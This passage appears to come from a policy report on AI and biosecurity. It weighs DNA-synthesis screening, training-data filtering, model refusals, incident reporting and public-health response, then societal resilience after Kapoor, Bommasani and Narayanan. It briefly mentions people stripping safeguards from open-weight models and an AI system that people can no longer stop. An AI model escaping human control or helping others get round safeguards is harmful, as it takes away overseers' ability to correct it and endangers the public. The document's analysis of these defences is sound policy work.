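| DNA-synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order | Delivery of dangerous genetic material |
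| Incident reporting | Developers, DNA companies, laboratories and whoever receives their reports | Repeated attempts that exploit the same weakness |
| Public-health response | Health agencies, clinics and hospitals | The spread of an outbreak that has already begun |

Data filtering depends on biosecurity experts to identify dangerous data. It can partly replace refusals and content filters in open-weight models, where Casper and Mindermann consider it the hardest safeguard to remove at present. They want developers to share their filters, because one company's filtering has no effect on another company's model. But data filtering cannot replace controls on materials, because the papers removed from training data are still in libraries.

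A company can update refusals and content filters within days of an incident report that describes a new way around them, whereas removing knowledge from a trained model is difficult. On a hosted service, refusals and content filters can therefore partly replace data filtering and let the developer keep knowledge that medical researchers need. They don't stop a person who switches to an open-weight model.

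Access rules let vetted researchers get answers that the filters block for everyone else, so the rules depend on reliable checks of who the researchers are and how they use their accounts. The rules make strict filters easier to justify, but they don't replace the filters or the screening of DNA orders.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the customer and the requested sequence. This screening is the closest thing to a substitute for AI safeguards, because it works the same way whether the customer got help from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. A government that achieved reliable screening everywhere would have less reason to worry about each new open-weight model. But a customer turned away by one company can try another, so Casper and Mindermann call for screening across the global supply chain. Companies that screen carefully lose business to those that don't, unless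 the law requires both to do so. Screening also cannot stop an attack that doesn't require ordered DNA.

Screeners also need help from AI researchers. Screeners check orders against lists of known hazards, so they need a warning if new design tools can produce hazards that the lists don't cover. Somebody has to be responsible for passing on that warning, and the law has to let companies share it without publishing details that attackers could use.

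Incident reporting helps the other layers work better, though it prevents nothing on its own. Suppose an AI company closes an account after several alarming requests, and a DNA company turns away an order from the same person a month later. Each company sees one suspicious event, and only an organisation that receives both reports can connect them. That organisation would need staff qualified to judge the reports, and rules that protect the many researchers whose work merely looks suspicious.

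The public-health response still works after every other layer has failed, and doctors don't need to know whether AI was involved. Its success depends heavily on speed. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about 1,000 in 30 days and about 10,000 in 40. An agency able to contain 5,000 cases would succeed if it acted on day 30 but not on day 40. Earlier warnings from companies or laboratories could let it act those ten days sooner. But even an excellent response begins after people have fallen ill, so it reduces the need for prevention without removing it.

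Uplift studies can help a government decide how to divide its money among these layers. If AI adds little to what a novice can do, screening and public health are better value than AI safeguards, because they also protect against natural outbreaks or attackers who never use AI. If later trials find a large effect, safeguards on the models become more urgent. Governments will need to repeat the trials as models improve, since a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of 2027.

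### Societal resilience

Societal resilience includes hospitals and disease surveillance. Casper and Mindermann's 2026 paper made resilience the fourth pillar of safety research. This pillar includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify an agent and trace its actions.

The need to combine technical and governance work is especially urgent in cybersecurity. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI capabilities have abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Software makers can use AI to repair the flaws faster, but some organisations will always install the repairs too late. A hospital that keeps offline backups and has practised working on paper can continue to treat patients after an attack. Engineers can design the backup system, but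 managers have to pay for it and give staff time to rehearse.

Once people are running a capable open-weight model without its safeguards, the remaining options are to make attacks harder to carry out and less damaging when they succeed.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience must become central. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't rely on aligning every model or keeping the best ones out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks.

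The "quadrant" in their title comes from a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives score high only on the first, because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share this view and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people take the obstacles seriously but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and try to make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

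They use the example of medicine, where AI might discover drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. They think people too often stop at this observation instead of asking how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. The same reasoning applies to defence against cyberattacks. If hospitals are slow to install security updates, finding flaws faster will not protect them until somebody changes how they maintain their computers.

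Even a resilient society cannot absorb every catastrophe. The agency in the outbreak example could handle 5,000 cases, and any real health service has a limit too. Societies also learn to cope mainly through repeated smaller failures. Banks have become better at stopping fraud because they see it every day, but nobody can practise recovering from a disaster that destroys the institutions needed for recovery. Losing control of a highly capable AI system might be irreversible in this way. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, which makes sense only if some failures have to be prevented.

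The objection weakens the case for making resilience central to every risk, but it does not refute Kapoor and colleagues, who favour a broad range of defences that includes alignment. For fraud and most cyberattacks, where failures are frequent and people can recover, a government can reasonably accept some harm and spend heavily on limiting the damage. Prevention deserves a larger share of spending for an engineered epidemic or an AI system that people can no longer stop, even though the evidence for those risks is less certain.

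Resilience also moves costs from the companies that create a risk to the people who prepare for it. If a developer releases a model that makes cyberattacks cheaper, hospitals have to buy better security whether or not they use AI. A legislature could make the developer contribute through liability or a levy. Engineers can help estimate how much the model adds to the hospitals' costs, but lawmakers have to decide who should pay.
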